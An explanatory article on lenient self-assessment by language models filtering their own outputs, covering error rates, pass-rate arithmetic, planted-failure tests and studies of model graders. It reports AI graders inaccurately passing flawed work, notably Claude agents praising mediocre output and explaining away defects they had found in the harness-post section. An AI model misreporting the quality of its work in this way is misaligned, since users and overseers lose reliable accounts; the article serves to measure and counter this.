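# Lenient self-assessment in language models asked to apply quality criteria to their own outputs

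## What does it mean for a model to filter its own work?

Self-filtering is the step in which a language model applies a quality standard to its own output and discards whatever fails. The items it keeps or discards are called candidates, and they can be research ideas, drafts, or papers from a literature search. People ask for this step because it takes little effort. A model can write fifty ideas in a minute, which is more than anyone wants to read, and the same model can shorten the list.

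In a hypothetical example, a researcher asks a model for 20 study proposals, then tells it to keep only the methodologically rigorous ones. A panel of experts would keep 8. The other 12 have defects that a first course in research methods covers, such as a missing comparison group or a sample too small to detect the effect. The model replies that all 20 qualify. This is a unanimous pass, in which the model judges that every candidate meets the standard. The researcher still has the same 20 proposals, now with an assurance that they are good.

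### What the model works from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on the text before it, but it can still plan ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The model had picked "rabbit" as its rhyme before it began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed that concept, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". A model grading text could likewise form its verdict before it writes the first word of its reasons, even when the reasons appear first in the output.

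Conversations with a chat model come in turns. A user turn is what the person sends, and an assistant turn is what the model replies. Anthropic's reference for developers describes its models as trained on alternating turns of this kind. By default the service keeps no memory between one turn and the next: as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains, the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every request. So when the researcher asks for the rigorous proposals, the model receives its 20 proposals back as text, marked as an assistant turn, with the new instruction underneath. (Blocks of the model's earlier reasoning may travel back with them.)

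A developer can write the earlier assistant turns by hand, and the model will continue from them as if they were its own. "Its own work" can therefore mean either text that the model produced or text that the conversation presents as the model's. An experimenter can separate the two by putting someone else's proposals into an assistant turn, or by putting the model's proposals into a user turn as though a colleague had sent them. The model shows self-attribution bias if it judges the same proposal more leniently when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

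### Graders, rubrics and two kinds of error

A grader is whatever judges the work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word for code and human reviewers as well as models. In self-filtering, the grader is the same model that produced the candidates, or another copy of it. A rubric breaks the standard into separate criteria, and the grader marks each one as met or not met. For the 20 proposals, "methodologically rigorous" might become four criteria: there is a comparison group, the sample size is justified, the outcome measure is fixed in advance, and the analysis deals with the obvious rival explanations.

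Two numbers describe how well a grader does. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good candidates that it passes. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad candidates that it rejects. In the example the model passes all 8 sound proposals, a TPR of 100%, and rejects none of the 12 flawed ones, a TNR of 0%. Here it is beside two other graders, also invented:

| Grader | Sound proposals passed (of 8) | Flawed proposals rejected (of 12) | TPR | TNR | Proposals kept |
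|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 8 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| Makes some errors both ways | 7 | 9 | 88% | 75% | 10 |
| Keeps the right number, mostly the wrong ones | 3 | 7 | 38% | 58% | 8 |

The grader in the bottom row keeps 8 proposals, the same number the experts would keep, but 5 of them are bad. Rejecting a plausible number of proposals therefore doesn't prove that a filter works.

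Why not just report accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right? Because accuracy flatters a lenient grader whenever most of the work is good. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, used TPR and TNR to study models that judged programming feedback for students, where only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A grader that approved every item in such a set without reading it would be right about 92.5% of the time. They also wrote down how the pieces fit together. If *g* is the share of candidates that are really good, then

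share passed = *g* × TPR + (1 − *g*) × (1 − TNR).

The first term is good work that the grader rightly passes, and the second is bad work that it wrongly passes. For the middle grader in the table, *g* is 0.4, so the share passed is 0.4 × 0.875 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.5, or 10 of the 20 proposals. The researcher sees only the pass rate and can't tell from it alone whether a high value comes from good candidates or a low TNR.

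Comparing these figures across papers requires checking which verdict each paper counts as "positive". *RARE* (2026), a framework for building tests of document search, treats "Fail" as the positive class, so what it calls recall is the TNR as defined above. It compares a language-model filter with human judgments on 480 items. In one filtering stage, the model rejected 69 of the 77 items that people failed, but also 51 of the 163 that people passed. Models can therefore err toward strictness as well as leniency when they grade, though RARE's designers wanted a strict filter because they preferred losing some valid content to letting flawed questions into a benchmark. The sample held equal numbers of items that the model had passed and failed, so these ratios may not hold for everything the filter processed.

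### Candidates that the model wrote and candidates that it selected

The model wrote the 20 proposals itself. Often, though, a model is asked to filter items it selected but did not write, such as papers from a search, and keep only those that meet the inclusion criteria. If it keeps a weak paper, any preference for its own phrasing cannot explain the decision, because someone else wrote the paper. Commitment to an earlier choice still could, since the model selected the paper a few turns earlier.

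Filtering also tends to start from a pool in which most items do not belong. In systematic reviews, which try to gather every relevant study on a question, this work is called *screening*. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) tested whether better-worded criteria would help language models screen papers. The new wording raised the mean F1 score slightly, from 0.16 to 0.19. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the true positive rate (TPR) with precision, the share of kept papers that belong. Precision stayed low, though several criteria became easier for the models to interpret. One of the old criteria had joined two conditions, that a paper was in English and that it described prototypes without a methodological perspective, and the models ignored the language condition entirely. This is a decent argument for putting each condition in a rubric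 on its own line.

A grader can have low precision mostly because few of the papers it receives belong, not because it is lenient. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a search returns 1,000 papers, of which 20 belong, and that a grader passes all 20 and rejects 90% of the rest. It still keeps 98 papers that do not belong, so its precision is 17%.

### When everything passes

The simplest explanation of a unanimous pass is that everything was good. If the researcher had submitted 20 designs that a methods panel had already vetted, "all 20 qualify" would be the right answer, and a grader that rejected any of them would be wrong. Software teams depend on near-unanimous passes. Anthropic's guide recommends that a regression suite, a set of tasks that a system already handles and must keep handling, pass at nearly 100%, so that any drop signals that something broke.

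Leniency is a tendency to pass work that fails the standard, whoever produced it. Self-preference is the narrower tendency to judge one's own work more favourably than other people's work of the same quality. Suppose a model passes all 20 of its own proposals when only 8 are sound, and then reviews a colleague's 20 proposals, of which 8 are also sound. If it passes all of the colleague's proposals too, it is lenient but shows no sign of self-preference. If it passes only the colleague's 8 sound proposals, it favours its own work. A model might also pass everything because the user seems to want good news. That would be sycophancy, which means fitting the answer to what the user seems to want at the expense of accuracy.

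A model can also loosen the standard. The researcher asked for rigour, but the model checked only whether each proposal describes a method. All 20 do, so its verdicts are correct by a standard that the researcher didn't set. *Judging the Judges* (2024) shows how hard it is to distinguish this from leniency by counting verdicts. It assumes that a judge gets an item right with some probability and marks the remaining items "correct" with another, which it calls leniency bias. For Llama2-70B, an open model from 2023, the two estimates were 0.66 and 0.99, meaning that it marked nearly all the remaining items "correct". Two other judges had leniency biases of 0.87 and 0.19, so this was not universal even then. The paper interprets high values as a sign that judges' criteria do not fully match their instructions. That may well be so, but a judge that applied the right criteria carelessly would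 produce the same numbers.

Finally, the standard may be too vague to exclude anything. "Keep only the promising ones" gives a grader no basis for rejecting a candidate, and gives no one else a basis for calling its verdict wrong. Anthropic's guide offers a good test, which is that two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on the task. The 20-proposal example passes by construction, because the experts agree on the 8. When experts disagree, there is no settled list of bad candidates from which to calculate TNR.

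A real case in which a model passed all its own ideas shows how hard these explanations are to separate. The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, proposes research ideas, runs experiments and writes the papers. To decide whether an idea is new, it searches a database of papers for up to ten rounds and labels the idea novel if it finds no clear match. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran it on GPT-4o in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. It labelled all 10 of its own ideas novel, along with both "seed" ideas the researchers had supplied. At least four of the twelve were already in the literature, including micro-batching, a well-known training technique.

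Self-preference is a poor explanation here, since the system passed the researchers' ideas as well as its own. Beel and his co-authors blame keyword matching, which would mean the system failed to find the earlier work. In their earlier tests, it had sometimes flagged an idea as not novel. Its reviewing module was also harsh, recommending rejection for all seven manuscripts the system had written and for nine of ten papers by humans, including four that human reviewers had accepted.

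More recent checks of this kind vary widely in how much they reject. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The test set had 380 proposals that were disguised copies of published papers and 400 model-generated ideas containing something that researchers later published. Sonnet 4.6 wrote both sets, so it was judging its own prose. The AI Scientist's novelty check rejected all 380 copies (a TNR of 100%) but also 52% of the 400 ideas (a TPR of 48%). The study replaced the check's live search with a fixed pool of papers, so the difference from the GPT-4o result can't be attributed to the model alone. ScholarEval, which scores a proposal's contributions against earlier papers, rejected nothing in either set under the pass rule the study gave it.

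### The case in Anthropic's harness post

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), posted on Anthropic's engineering blog on 24 March, includes an account of lenient self-assessment in Claude, a model Anthropic sells. The post describes months of work on getting Claude to design web pages and build whole applications unattended. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tasks and tools and passes its output along.

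Rajasekaran found that when the agents (models that act through tools over many steps) were asked to evaluate their own work, they tended to praise it confidently, even when a human could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can determine whether a layout is polished or generic, but he sometimes saw poor judgment on work with checkable outcomes too.

He also set up a separate grader to test the applications, in a harness that first ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In early runs he saw it find real problems, then "talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal" and pass the application. This is rationalisation, which means explaining away a flaw already noticed. It differs from praising a mediocre page, and an inability to see flaws cannot explain it, because the grader had written the defect down. This is not strictly self-filtering, since the grader was judging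 another agent's work, though both agents were Claude. The grader also tested superficially and missed subtle bugs.

All this is one engineer's observation, and the post doesn't report how often the grader excused a defect, or its true positive and true negative rates. The standard was Rajasekaran's own judgment: he read the grader's logs, looked for verdicts that differed from his, and rewrote its instructions until he found its grading reasonable. An engineer with different tastes might have called some of the approvals he disagreed with correct. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) repeats that agents often overrate their results, but it is reporting on the post and adds no data. The account is still somewhat credible because Rajasekaran read the logs closely and had little reason to make his employer's model look lenient.

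## What does a report that everything passed tell you?

A report that everything passed is informative only if the grader would have rejected a bad candidate. In an October 2025 study of programming feedback, Jain and colleagues measured how often graders reject bad candidates.

### How often graders reject bad work

The researchers had 14 language models, ranging from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write feedback on each of 366 faulty Python programs from high-school assignments. The same 14 models then marked every comment valid or invalid. A comment was invalid if its advice was wrong or if it referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Human experts also labelled the comments written by six of the models.

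Most of the graders passed more than 96% of the valid comments (the TPR) and rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones (the TNR). The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the highest TNR, but passed only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest TPR.

Because so few comments are invalid, accuracy is a poor measure of how well a grader catches them. A grader with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% is right on about 91% of the 5,973 comments with human labels, slightly fewer than a grader that passes everything unread. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates give an accuracy of 81.5%. Ranking these three graders by accuracy would put the one that passes everything first and Gemini, which catches the most invalid comments, last.

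The graders also tended to miss the same things. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14. If each grader had caught a random quarter of the invalid comments, only about 2% would have got past them all. Most graders caught less than a quarter, but that seems to explain only some of the gap. A second model's agreement is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

These rates measure leniency in general, since each grader mostly judged other models' feedback. They also come from one task, and rates on other tasks are very different. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), graders from the GPT, Grok and Gemini families flagged between 78% and 91% of the errors that the experimenters had induced in answers based on supplied documents, and they did about as well on answers they had written themselves. *SLMJury* (2026) found that small open models leaned mildly toward acceptance. For its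 three best graders (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B), 60–65% of grading mistakes were wrong answers accepted. That figure depends on how many wrong answers there were to accept, so it isn't a TNR.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reported worse results. It tested whether five models could distinguish AI agents that had completed a task from agents that had only appeared to, on a set of customer-service tasks called tau2-bench. The best AUROC under any prompt was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When it was given the full task specification, which was more than the agent itself had seen, it scored 0.632. The graders tended to treat a long and busy series of actions as a sign that the task was done.

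So there is no general TNR to look up. The 25% from Jain and colleagues is reasonable for a worked example, but anyone who relies on a filter needs the TNR for their own task.

### From error rates to a pass rate

The pass rate depends on these two rates and on *g*, the share of candidates that really meet the standard, through the formula given earlier:

pass rate = *g* × TPR + (1 − *g*) × (1 − TNR).

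In the 20-proposal example, 8 proposals are sound and 12 are flawed. With a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, the grader passes on average 8 × 0.96 = 7.7 sound proposals and 12 × 0.75 = 9 flawed ones, or about 16.7 in total. Discarding the three or four proposals that fail therefore raises the share of sound proposals from 40% to 46%.

The pass rate of 83% is also about twice the true share of sound proposals. Yet the same grader looks nearly harmless on a pile of mostly good work. If 92.5% of the candidates are good, as in the feedback data, it passes about 94% of them, which is less than two points too many. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out where the error changes sign. The pass rate overstates the share of good work whenever that share is below

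(1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR),

and understates it above that point. For these rates the crossover is at about 95%. A grader can thus come out of a test on polished work with a good record and be close to useless on a list of rough ideas, which is where people most want a filter.

A pass rate depends on the grader as well as the quality of the work. In the feedback study, human experts found 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments valid, while the 14 models' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The largest error was an underestimate, so a low pass rate doesn't prove that the work is bad either.

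### Why 20 out of 20 is surprising

A grader with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 would usually reject something. Suppose that its verdicts are independent, meaning that its verdict on one proposal has no bearing on its verdict on the next. The chance that it passes all 20 is then

0.96⁸ × 0.75¹² ≈ 0.023,

or about 2%. If a unanimous pass arrives anyway, then either the proposals are better than the example supposes, or the grader's TNR is lower than 25%, or the verdicts weren't independent.

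If all 20 proposals were sound, this grader would pass the whole list 0.96²⁰ = 44% of the time, which is 19 times as often as it would pass the list with 12 flawed proposals. A unanimous pass would therefore be quite good evidence of a good list, provided that the grader is known to have these error rates and to judge each proposal separately. If the grader never rejects anything, a unanimous pass is no evidence of quality.

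In the example, the experts have already established that 12 proposals are flawed, so a report that everything passed must be the grader's error. With its TPR still at 0.96, the grader would need a TNR of about 3% to have an even chance of passing the whole list.

The other possibility is that the grader gives something like one verdict to the whole list. Suppose one grader independently catches each flawed proposal with a probability of 25%, while another reads one list in four with care, rejecting everything flawed in it, and approves the other three lists outright. Both have a TNR of 25%, so an average error rate can't distinguish them. But the first passes all 12 flawed proposals only 3% of the time, and the second does so 75% of the time. That difference matters a great deal to someone who submits a single list.

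Some evidence suggests that verdicts in a shared prompt affect one another. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, asked language models for verdicts on 25 unrelated items per prompt. The items were social-media comments to check for harm, short answers by students, and reviews to convert into star ratings, with 2,000 items per task. The main experiments used five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When the researchers regrouped the same items into new random batches, 11–22% of the decisions on harm and student answers changed. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction changed 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points fewer. Qwen3-4B judged one correct answer about an organism's range of tolerance "correct" when it was alone in the prompt, "partial" in two batches and "correct" in a third, with high confidence each time.

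Xie and Alanwar also examined how one item affects the verdict on another. A model writing its twelfth verdict has already read all 25 items and written 11 verdicts. When they replaced the model's earlier verdicts partway through with verdicts from a different batch, 7–23% of the later decisions changed. Replacing the neighbouring items' texts changed 9–26%. The first item in a batch, which the model judges before it has written any verdicts, was the most stable. When they reordered the other items, the decision on the first changed 4.0% of the time, compared with roughly 10–12% for the other positions they examined.

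This makes it plausible that a run of passes could make a grader more likely to pass the next candidate, but the experiment shows only that verdicts depend on what surrounds them, not that the surroundings make a grader more lenient. The models were also judging other people's work, not their own. The effect was smaller in models with 14 to 32 billion parameters (6–15% of decisions) and nearly disappeared for star ratings, where the right answer is usually obvious (2.9–3.9%), though judging methodological rigour is probably more like the ambiguous tasks.

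Dependence can also come from the candidates. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate science, reports that idea-generating agents tend to repeat themselves. Suppose that all 12 flawed proposals lack a comparison group because the model wrote them from the same template. A grader that misses the problem in one proposal will probably miss it in all 12, even if it sees each in a fresh conversation.

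Finally, the software around the grader can produce a unanimous pass on its own. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chat agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, and human reviewers then confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the grading model had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but none of those notes led to a failure. The gate failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule, and it did not use the grader's scores. The exact rates don't carry over to other systems, because the study covered one company's product and weighted its test conversations toward difficult cases. But it is still worth reading what the grader wrote about individual candidates before concluding anything about the model from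 a unanimous pass.

### Testing a filter with planted failures

A researcher can test directly whether a filter rejects bad work by adding planted failures to the list it screens. The researcher writes 10 proposals in the same format and tone as the real ones, each with a defect that any methods panel would reject, and mixes them into the list at random without telling the model. The researcher then gives the usual instruction and counts how many of the 10 the model puts in the "rigorous" pile.

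Suppose that all 10 come back. If the filter's true TNR is *t* and its verdicts are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *t*)¹⁰. A filter with a TNR of 50% would let all 10 through about once in a thousand tries, so that value is hardly credible. The 95% upper bound is the value of *t* at which the chance falls to 5%:

*t* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26.

The result is compatible with any true negative rate (TNR) from 0 to 26%. When the filter rejects every planted failure, the same calculation in reverse gives a lower bound on that rate.

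| Planted failures | If all pass, TNR is at most | If the filter rejects all, TNR is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 60 | 5% | 95% |

For larger numbers of planted failures, the upper bound is about 3 divided by that number. Zhang and colleagues applied this "rule of three" to the coffee-ordering gate. It had caught none of the 23 confirmed defects, so its catch rate could be at most about 13%.

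Ten planted failures are enough to expose a filter that lets everything through, but too few to show that a filter is good. If the filter rejects 7 of the 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true negative rate (TNR) runs from roughly 35% to 93%.

The bounds also assume that the grader judges each item independently. If it gives one verdict to the whole list, 10 planted failures in that list count as a single observation, which can only rule out a TNR above 95%. Spreading the planted failures over several lists, each in a new conversation, avoids this problem and takes a few more minutes.

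The planted defects should resemble the ones that the model's own proposals are likely to have, because a model may catch one kind of error and miss another. In *Judging the Judges*, researchers sorted a small Llama model's wrong answers to trivia questions by type of error. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague or incomplete, such as the list of Tudor monarchs "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth". For Llama-3 70B, the figures were 96.6% and 23.3%. Each model's TNR was therefore very high or very low, depending on which errors were in the test. A researcher who plants only absurd proposals will overrate the filter.

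A few absurd answers are still worth including, because graders don't always reject them. In the same study, the researchers had a dummy contestant answer every question with "Yes" or "Sure". Several graders marked a good number of these answers correct. Llama-2 70B was among the worst, although it agreed fairly well with people on ordinary answers.

A filter that rejects everything gets a perfect score on a test made only of planted failures. To account for this in their test of novelty checks, Liu and colleagues ran each of their 380 disguised copies of published papers twice. In the first run, the check could search a pool that included the original paper, so it should reject the copy. In the second, they had removed the original, so the same text should pass. One check, adapted from an earlier study of AI-generated research ideas, rejected all 380 copies in the first run and 359 in the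 second, so its rejections had almost nothing to do with the original papers. The check from CoI-Agent, another idea-generating system, rejected 368 in the first run, slightly fewer than the other check, but only 31 in the second.

A researcher can do the same with study proposals by planting both the flawed proposal and a repaired version that differs only in including the missing comparison group. The two versions don't need to go in the same list. A filter that passes both has missed the flaw, and one that rejects both may be doing so for another reason, such as the topic or the writing.

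Planted failures are useful to companies even when their graders are too strict. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, runs 21 automated graders on its product. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes how false alarms became the team's main problem, because genuine failures were so rare that false alarms outnumbered them even at a rate of 1%. If one output in 1,000 is bad, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 10 false alarms for every real failure. The team made the graders less sensitive, then used a pool of severe cases that should always fail to check that the graders hadn't become too lenient. This case is a counterweight to Jain and colleagues, because it shows that leniency is not every grader's main fault.

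### Correcting the pass rate

Once planted failures and known good candidates have supplied a TNR and a TPR, it's tempting to work backwards from the pass rate to the true share of good candidates. The algebra is short. Collecting the terms in *g* gives

pass rate = *g* × (TPR + TNR − 1) + (1 − TNR),

and solving for *g* gives

*g* = (pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues adapted it to language-model graders and added a confidence interval. Jain and colleagues used the same relation in a regression that estimates the quality of several models' work at once.

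The correction works well when the grader is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly identified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones. These rates make the denominator in the formula 0.84, so the correction adjusts the raw figure without magnifying its errors much. However, judging whether two items match is much easier than judging quality.

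The trouble starts when TPR + TNR is close to 1, because the denominator is then close to 0. A sum of exactly 1 means that the grader passes bad candidates as often as good ones, so its pass rate carries no information about quality and no formula can recover any. Near that point, small accidents produce huge swings. In a list of 20, one extra pass raises the pass rate by 5 percentage points. The estimate of *g* moves by 5 points divided by the denominator:

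| Grader | TPR | TNR | TPR + TNR − 1 | Change in estimated *g* per extra pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical good grader | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in the feedback study | 0.838 | 0.535 | 0.37 | 13 points |
| Worked example | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 24 points |
| Hypothetical near-automatic approval | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 250 points |

With the rates from the worked example, the estimated share of sound proposals is 24% if 16 out of 20 pass, 48% if 17 pass, and 71% if 18 pass. Errors in the TNR also change the estimate a lot. If 17 proposals pass and the true TNR is 0.20 instead of 0.25, the estimate falls from 48% to 31%. A test with 10 planted failures is far too small to distinguish those two TNR values.

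*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable and its intervals can widen sharply as the denominator shrinks. Lee and colleagues calculated how many human-labelled examples are needed for a grader with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, which is much better than most of the graders in the feedback study. At an observed pass rate of 30%, it took about 200 examples to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. Reading the 20 proposals directly would be less work than labelling that many examples.

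TPR + TNR can also fall below 1. One of the novelty checks that Liu and colleagues tested was an originality rating from a system called ResearchAgent. At the pass mark the study chose for it, the rating rejected 89% of the disguised copies, but also 98.5% of the ideas that researchers later published. With equal numbers of each, most of what it passed would be copies. Lee and colleagues' correction requires TPR + TNR to be greater than 1, so it can't be used with a grader like this.

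The correction fails when every output passes, even if the grader is decent. With a pass rate of 1, the formula gives *g* = TNR / (TPR + TNR − 1), which is never below 100% because TPR can't exceed 1. For the worked example it comes to 119%. Capping that at 100% would leave the researcher with the grader's original verdict that every proposal is sound. For a grader that passes everything, with a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion about their silent gate, arguing that when a gate reports no defects, there is nothing to scale up, and only independent human review can put a limit on the true number.

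The correction also assumes that TPR and TNR are the same for the new candidates as for the ones used to measure them, and better statistics won't remove the need for this assumption. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the new batch contains a different proportion of good work, which is an advantage over some rival methods. But the trivia results above suggest that a grader's TNR depends heavily on the kind of flaw. A TNR measured on proposals with no comparison group may be of little help with proposals whose outcome measure doesn't capture what they set out to study.

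### Direct tests of self-filtering

None of these studies reproduces the situation in the 20-proposal example. A direct test would have a model write a list of candidates, tell it in the same conversation to keep only those that meet a standard, and compare its selections with experts' verdicts. Two searches of the preprint literature in October 2026 found no such experiment, but they were narrow and didn't cover the wider web, so one may well exist.

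The closest test is Liu and colleagues' study of novelty checks, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged proposals it had also written. The study had many proposals and known right answers. But the model saw one proposal at a time, in a separate procedure, so it never judged a list it had just produced. The criterion was also novelty, which a grader can check against earlier papers, whereas there is no equivalent archive to search for rigour.

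Xie and Alanwar's experiment involves a list, but the model doesn't judge its own work. The feedback study includes both conditions to a small extent, since in each call the grader judged all of one model's comments on a program, and sometimes that model was the grader itself. Because the grader judged the comments together, the study's error rates already include any influence the comments had on one another, which is a reason to be cautious about multiplying those rates as if they were independent.

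People are building self-filtering into research systems. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-4.1 proposes scientific laws based on published papers and labels each one by how novel it is. The system then removes the laws labeled unoriginal. The paper reports only the total left after this step, which doesn't show how many familiar laws were mistakenly kept. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes other systems that use the same loop of generating ideas and filtering them for novelty, and cites a well-known comparison with human experts in which the agents had trouble evaluating their own ideas.

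The missing experiment needs only a few dozen lists, expert labels for the candidates, and some deliberately flawed candidates paired with corrected versions. The most informative addition would be to have the model judge every candidate twice, once in the full list and once alone in a new conversation. If the flawed candidates pass in the list but fail alone, the list is causing the leniency, and asking about one candidate at a time would be a simple remedy.

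## Can models judge methodological rigour?

A model that can't recognise a weak design in someone else's paper will probably miss the same weakness in its own proposals, whether or not it favours its own work. The best evidence on how well models judge rigour comes from medicine, where reviewers grade studies with standard instruments and publish their ratings, so researchers can compare a model's ratings with theirs.

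### What reviewers check

Reviewers who combine the results of clinical trials usually rate each trial with a risk-of-bias tool from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews. The current version, RoB 2, covers five things that can make a result misleading: flawed randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, poor outcome measurement and selective reporting. The reviewer rates the trial as "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk" in each area, then gives an overall rating, which is "low risk" only if all five ratings are. Many published reviews still use the older RoB 1.

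AMSTAR 2 is a similar tool for systematic reviews. It has 16 questions, such as whether two people selected the studies independently and whether the authors combined the results with appropriate statistics. Seven are critical, and the answers lead to an overall rating from high to critically low.

CHEERS 2022 is a 28-item reporting checklist for health economics. Readers use it to check, for instance, whether the authors state whose costs they counted, over what period, and at what rate they discounted future costs. A study with a badly chosen discount rate can still satisfy the checklist by reporting the rate and a reason for it. A perfect CHEERS score therefore shows that a study is well documented, but not that its methods are rigorous.

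### Strict and lenient at the same time

In an early test, *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025) had Claude 2, a model from 2023, rate 100 trials with the RoB 2 criteria and compared its ratings with those in Cochrane reviews. The overall ratings matched for 41% of the trials. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that happen by luck, was 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Switching to Claude 3 made little difference.

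Newer models did no better on RoB 2. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 in spring 2025 on 200 trials, half with RoB 1 and half with RoB 2. Kappa was 0.27 to 0.39 on RoB 1 but only 0.06 to 0.13 on RoB 2.

On RoB 2 the models tended to give worse ratings than people had, and most of them found at least "some concerns" in the majority of trials. Yet they also missed many of the worst trials. The published rates imply that people had rated about 20 of the 100 trials as high risk, which gives these approximate counts:

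| Model | High-risk trials rated high risk (of 20) | Other trials rated high risk (of 80) | Share of trials with any concern that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 11 | 18 | 96% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 10 | 16 | 98% |
| Grok 3 | 4 | 9 | 94% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 47% |

Whether o3 looks strict or lenient therefore depends on the researcher's cutoff. If only low-risk trials may stay, o3 removes nearly every trial that people had doubts about, along with some that they had cleared. If only high-risk trials must go, it keeps 9 of the 20. An instruction such as "keep only the rigorous ones" doesn't specify which cutoff the researcher wants.

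Missing trial protocols do not seem to explain the models' strictness. The models failed to find publicly available protocols, and it is hard to rule out selective reporting without one. But when Nyrhi and colleagues used the human rating for selective reporting wherever a protocol was unavailable, o3's overall kappa stayed at about 0.05.

Human reviewers, the benchmark for these models, also disagree with each other. Sahu's (2026) letter responding to the Claude 2 study, *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, cites a kappa of just 0.16 among experienced reviewers using RoB 2. By that measure, the models of 2025 were not far below people, and some of their apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. The models also disagreed with themselves, which is harder to excuse. When Nyrhi's team ran each model twice on the same trials, kappa between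 the two runs was only 0.34 to 0.52.

Even the 2026 publications mostly describe older models. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) appeared in September but reports a study finished in February 2025. Current models may well judge rigour better.

On AMSTAR 2, the direction of the errors changed from question to question. Yao, Ergun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the methodologic quality of systematic reviews using generative large language models*, gave a tool based on GPT-4 the 16 questions and 114 systematic reviews from urology journals. These are the questions with some of the largest gaps, plus one with none:

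| AMSTAR 2 question | Reviews passed by people | Reviews passed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Did two people select the studies? | 68% | 97% |
| Were the statistics for combining results appropriate? | 51% | 94% |
| Did the authors explain differences between the studies' results? | 76% | 76% |
| Did the authors describe the included studies in enough detail? | 61% | 26% |
| Did two people extract the data? | 37% | 14% |

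These pass rates put limits on the model's error rates. On the question about selecting studies, people failed 36 reviews and the model failed 3, so its TNR was at most 8% (3 of 36). On the question about describing studies, people passed 69 reviews and the model passed 30, so its TPR was at most 43% (30 of 69). The gap on statistics is harder to interpret because that question applies only to reviews with a meta-analysis, and people may have scored reviews without one differently from the model.

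Most of this did not show in the overall ratings. The model put 89% of the reviews in the same category as people did, rated 7% too low, and rated 3.5% too high. A researcher who checked only the overall category would conclude that the model was accurate and, if anything, slightly strict.

Yao and colleagues then gave the model step-by-step instructions based on the human reviewers' form. Average agreement on the seven critical questions rose from 77% to about 93%. Much of the earlier disagreement seems to have arisen because the model had not been told how people applied each question, at least for this instrument.

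### Why adequacy is harder to judge than presence

Suppose a proposal compares pupils whose parents accept free tutoring with pupils whose parents decline it. A model can confirm from a single sentence that the proposal has a control group. But the control group is poor, because parents who accept tutoring may also help more with homework. To detect this problem, the model has to infer how the two groups differ before the tutoring starts, which the proposal may never mention.

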